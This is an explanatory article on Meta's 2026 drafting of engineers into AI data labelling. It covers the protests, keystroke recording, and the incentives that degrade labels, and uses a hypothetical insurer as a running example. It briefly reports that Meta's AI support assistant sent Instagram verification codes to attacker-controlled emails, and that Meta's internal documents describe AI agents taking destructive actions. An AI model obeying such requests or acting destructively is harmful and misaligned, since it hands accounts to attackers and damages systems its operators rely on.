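His totals suggest that the higher range can't apply to the whole company. He estimates that the unit has 4,000 to 5,000 of Meta's roughly 25,000 software engineers, or 16% to 20%. Some teams may well have lost half their engineers, but others must then have lost a much smaller share. Even the unit's total may overstate how many people label all day, since Tronco says the unit also helps put models into Meta's products.

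### Protest and retreat

In June someone interrupted a presentation on a video call open to thousands of employees to insult an AI executive. One member of the unit told WIRED that it was "literally the gulag", and another said most people found the work "soul-crushing". WIRED spoke to only three current employees, all anonymously, so their remarks can't show how common these feelings were.

The executives' own messages are stronger evidence. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* reports that Zuckerberg acknowledged in a memo on Friday 12 June that the changes had "caused distress" and wrote that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more". He also promised that there would be no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. The following Monday, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote that Meta had undermined employees' trust that it would value their expertise. Cole's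 (2026) *Mark Zuckerberg Faces Andrew Bosworth Criticism Over 'Atrocious' AI Rollout* reports that Bosworth called the company's explanation of the plan "atrocious".

On the same Friday as Zuckerberg's memo, Saba announced that people whom Meta had forced into the unit could apply for other jobs in the company. They had no right to return to their old jobs and had to find a team that would take them, and Meta had recently scrapped plans to fill 6,000 open positions. There is no public count of how many have left the unit.

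Meta also promised to limit managers to about 20 direct reports each. Some managers in Applied AI had up to 50, which must have left them little time to look at anyone's work. The unit still existed in September, when Tronco reported that Meta was asking some of the unit's members whether they wanted to become managers again, and this time the move was voluntary.

### Recording clicks and keystrokes

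In April Meta announced a separate programme, the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks. Meta wanted to build AI agents that could do everyday computer tasks, and argued that the agents needed real examples of people doing them. It said the data were "not used for any other purpose", according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*.

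At first employees couldn't opt out. The programme covered staff in the United States, and Orosz understands that data-protection rules kept it out of Britain. More than 1,600 employees eventually signed a petition against it. On 2 June Meta told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

Three weeks later Meta stopped the recording because sensitive data had been visible to the whole company (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 22 June 2026). Meta gave no date for restarting it (Fadilpašić, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*, 2026). In mid-September Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the programme as suspended.

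Employees cannot easily verify a promise to use recordings only for training. In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it had used internal AI systems and activity-monitoring data to choose whom to lay off in May, and that the layoffs disproportionately affected people on medical, parental or family leave. The allegations are unproven, and the data may not have come from the same programme, but the lawsuit shows how employees fear such data might be used.

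That fear can also affect the data. If the insurer recorded its assessors' screens and they suspected that managers were watching, they might open every document in a file and scroll slowly through it, whether or not it helped them decide. A model trained on the recordings would learn to do the same. Assessors would also probably pause the recording when handling the most sensitive claims, so the training data would contain few examples of those.

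The insurer could collect much less. To learn how assessors investigate a claim, it needs to know which documents they opened, in what order, and what they decided. Its claims software can record those steps without capturing passwords, private messages or anything typed in another program. The insurer should also keep the records where assessors' managers can't see them, and delete them on a fixed date.

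### What happened as a result?

The labelling transfers, the recording programme and a round of layoffs happened within a few weeks, so their effects are hard to separate. On 20 May Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff.

| Claim | Public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Morale fell | Employees' accounts, the petition and executives' own messages | Layoffs and recording also caused anger |
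| Engineers wanted to leave | A jump in May in sign-ups from Meta to a service that prepares people for job interviews | Signing up isn't the same as leaving |
| Teams lost people they needed | Orosz's conversations with engineers | Layoffs removed some of them |
| The transfers caused more technical failures | More incidents during the year, and one serious security failure | Greater use of AI is another explanation |
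| Employees produced poor training data | None | Nobody has published a measurement |
| Employees' work improved Meta's models | None | Nobody has published a comparison |

The security failure happened on 30 May, when attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send a verification code to an email address they controlled. Orosz reports that Instagram's trust and safety team had lost about half its staff to labelling and layoffs, including some of its most senior members. He blames both the staff shortage and the use of code written by AI and reviewed only by another AI. His account is plausible and draws on conversations with insiders, but Meta hasn't published its own analysis.

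InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026) summarises internal figures that Reuters obtained on failures across the company. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%, and the time employees spent fixing such problems rose by 70%. But changes to Meta's code rose by 220% in a year, and new or updated features that reached users rose by 36%. If the figures cover the same period, incidents grew about as fast as features and much more slowly than code changes. Internal documents also describe AI agents taking destructive actions that a person would be unlikely to take. The figures therefore don't show how many failures the transfers caused.

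The claim that unhappy engineers produced bad data is an inference. It is plausible, because a bored engineer is more likely to write only the "Ali, Ali, Bea" test. But engineers assigned to the work might have done it carefully anyway, out of professional pride or because their performance reviews depended on it.

There is no public evidence of whether the unit's work made Meta's newer Muse models better or worse. A Meta insider told Big Technology, a newsletter, that Muse Spark had been very well received and that the company had the data it needed, while The Next Web described the response to what was then Meta's latest model as muted. Both statements came before the newer models were released, and neither was about the employees' tasks.

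Meta could find out by training two copies of the same model, one on employees' tasks and the other on the same number of contractors' tasks, and testing both on new problems. A cheaper check is mutation testing, which involves inserting known faults into a correct program and counting how many an engineer's tests catch. If tests by engineers required to do the work caught 60% of the faults and volunteers' tests caught 80%, Meta would have evidence that being required to do the work was associated with weaker tests. It would still need to check that the two groups had similar experience and similar tasks.

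### Hiring outside specialists instead

Hiring outside contractors to label data doesn't take employees away from their teams, and contractors can turn the work down. According to Orosz, suppliers of training data offer developers more than $100 an hour for tasks like those at Meta. But contractors know less about the company's systems than employees do, and some secretly use chatbots to do the work.

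OpenAI's Stagecraft project, which uses outside specialists, puts each submission through three reviews. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of the faults that the review instructions cover, only 2.7% of those faults get past all three. But if a fifth of all faults are of a kind that the instructions don't cover and nobody looks for, about 22% of all faults still get through. A fourth review of the same kind would barely reduce that figure, but a reviewer with different knowledge might catch some of the faults that the others don't look for.

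Google has relied on contractors to rate its chatbots' answers, sometimes under short time limits. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that some people rating Bard, Google's early chatbot, had as little as three minutes per answer. In 2025 the Guardian reported that the limit for some people rating its successor, Gemini, had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, although they had to read and check about 500 words. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes. If the text contains ten facts to check, a 15-minute limit leaves less than 80 seconds for each, including any time spent writing. Raters with so little time will tend to trust answers that sound right, and their ratings will train the model to produce such answers.

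### Why good experts might give poor labels

Paying labellers per task rewards speed. Suppose the insurer hires outside labellers at £5 per claim, and 15% of claims should be referred. A careful labeller takes ten minutes per claim, gets 92% right and earns £30 an hour. Someone who waits two minutes and clicks "pay" every time gets 85% right and earns £150 an hour.

If the company checked 10% of the labels and fined people for the mistakes it found, the fine would have to be about £300 per mistake before careful work paid better than rushing. The careful labeller would then earn only about £16 an hour. Paying by the hour is simpler, although a daily quota can bring back the pressure to rush.

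Salaried employees have performance reviews to worry about. Orosz describes a system at Meta in which managers compete to get high ratings for their staff, and engineers learn to keep all their metrics above their colleagues'. In the spring, engineers heard that reviews would consider how many tokens they used (tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure the use of language models). Meta also had an internal ranking of token use. Some employees started running AI tools just to raise their count, and the company used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or very roughly 25 million per employee per day.

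Rewarding employees based on labelling metrics would probably encourage the same behaviour. If the insurer's managers rewarded the number of claims labelled, assessors would choose short files. If they rewarded agreement with colleagues, assessors would learn to guess the popular answer, and their labels would no longer show what they thought.

Many experts also suspect that they are training their replacements, and at Meta they had reason to. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes Project OT ("Organisation Transformation"), in which executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60% and giving AI agents much of their work. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that Meta has acknowledged the project and described it as an effort to cut costs, redesign teams and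 move staff into priority areas, including producing training data. Meta told Reuters that it never planned to dismiss 60% of its whole workforce.

On 19 May, the night before the first round of job cuts, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second. Reuters couldn't establish why. By then many employees were convinced that their work was partly meant to replace them.

An assessor with that fear can click the correct button but leave the reason blank, or give a reason that omits the phone call to the plumber that settled the matter. Every label would be correct and agreement would stay high, but the insurer would lose the knowledge it wanted from its experts. Managers should therefore say what the model is for before they ask for labels, and they shouldn't imply that nobody will lose a job because of it if they can't promise that.

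Rank can distort labels as well. Some of Google's contractors told the Guardian that when two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, and the more forceful one sometimes pressed the other to give in. The pressure is likely to be worse between employees when one decides on the other's promotion. The insurer can have everyone label separately first, as its disputes panel does, and also hide names and job titles until the group has decided.

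### Work that nobody gets credit for

Meta's engineers worried that labelling would damage their careers, and Orosz notes that none seemed eager to put it on their public profiles. Sambasivan and colleagues examined the low status of such work in a 2021 study, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. They interviewed 53 people in India, Africa and the United States who built AI systems for uses such as health care and farming, and 92% of them had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem in the data caused trouble later.

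About a third of the interviewees described cascades that came from conflicting rewards. In some projects, nurses or other frontline workers had to collect data on top of their normal duties, with little training or benefit to themselves, while developers were rewarded for better models. An assessor whose manager counts settled claims and ignores labels would face a similar conflict. The interviewees weren't a random sample, so the 92% isn't an estimate for AI projects in general.

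Higher pay alone wouldn't remove employees' unhappiness about labelling. The employees Meta drafted into it kept their salaries, and were still unhappy about losing interesting work and control over their careers. An insurer could instead count labelling as part of the job when it sets targets, and credit assessors by name when their objections lead to a better guideline.

### The case for using employees

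Employees know things that an outsider would take months to learn. A claims assessor knows that one office writes "see notes" when a surveyor has visited, and that a local plumber always writes receipts by hand. Assessors can also read the rest of the file or ask the colleague who handled the claim.

A company may also use its own employees to label data because the data is confidential. The insurer's files contain bank details, medical information and photographs of people's homes, and it may not be allowed to send them to freelancers. Keeping the work inside a company doesn't guarantee secrecy, as Meta's leak of recorded activity showed, so the insurer still has to limit which employees can see which files.

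The Next Web summarises the writer Jon Markman's commercial argument that good training data may be worth more to Meta than any single model, because competitors can build similar models but can't easily get the same data. On that view, Meta was right to put some of its best people on the work. That depends on them producing better data than contractors would, which nobody outside the company can check.

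The best argument for having employees label data may be that they learn from the model and change what it does. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman followed the development of a hiring system at a large international organisation for two years. The developers at first wanted to keep the hiring experts' judgement out of the system, because they expected to find more objective patterns in the data. But a system built without the experts risked being irrelevant to the people who had to use it. Working on the system made both groups examine how they reached their conclusions, and they ended up combining machine learning with the experts' knowledge.

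This is one case, and the researchers studied how the system developed rather than whether it hired better people. But it describes labellers learning from a model's errors and challenging the guideline behind them, which a contractor paid per label seldom gets to do. If the insurer's model keeps referring claims with handwritten receipts, an assessor who sees the investigators' results may notice that the receipts are harmless. The assessor can then challenge the guideline, and may also stop making the same mistake on new claims. This requires the assessor to see the model's errors and have the authority to question the guideline.

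### Part of the job, or a different job?

Meta moved people out of their teams altogether. *The Pulse* reports that some teams lost critical knowledge when their engineers were moved. The draftees also stopped working on the products that had given them their expertise.

The insurer could move 40 of its 200 assessors into full-time labelling, or ask all 200 to label one day a week. Both options use 200 working days a week, which produces 7,200 labels at ten minutes per claim and six hours of labelling a day. Either way, the insurer loses a fifth of its capacity to handle claims unless it hires more people.

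If all 200 people label one day a week, however, no office loses its only expert on subsidence, and assessors keep seeing new kinds of claim. The labels also reflect the judgement of all 200 people rather than the habits of 40. But 40 full-time labellers would need less training in total and would know the guideline better. A small permanent group could maintain the guideline and settle disputes while everyone else takes turns labelling.

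Volunteers would probably be happier than people assigned to the work, but they might all come from the same two enthusiastic offices. The insurer could ask for volunteers in every office and offer them a fixed term, such as six months, with a written right to return to their old post. It should also tell them beforehand who will see their labels, whether the labels can affect their performance review and what the company will do with the time the model saves. If too few people in Bristol volunteer on those terms, managers should ask why before assigning anyone.
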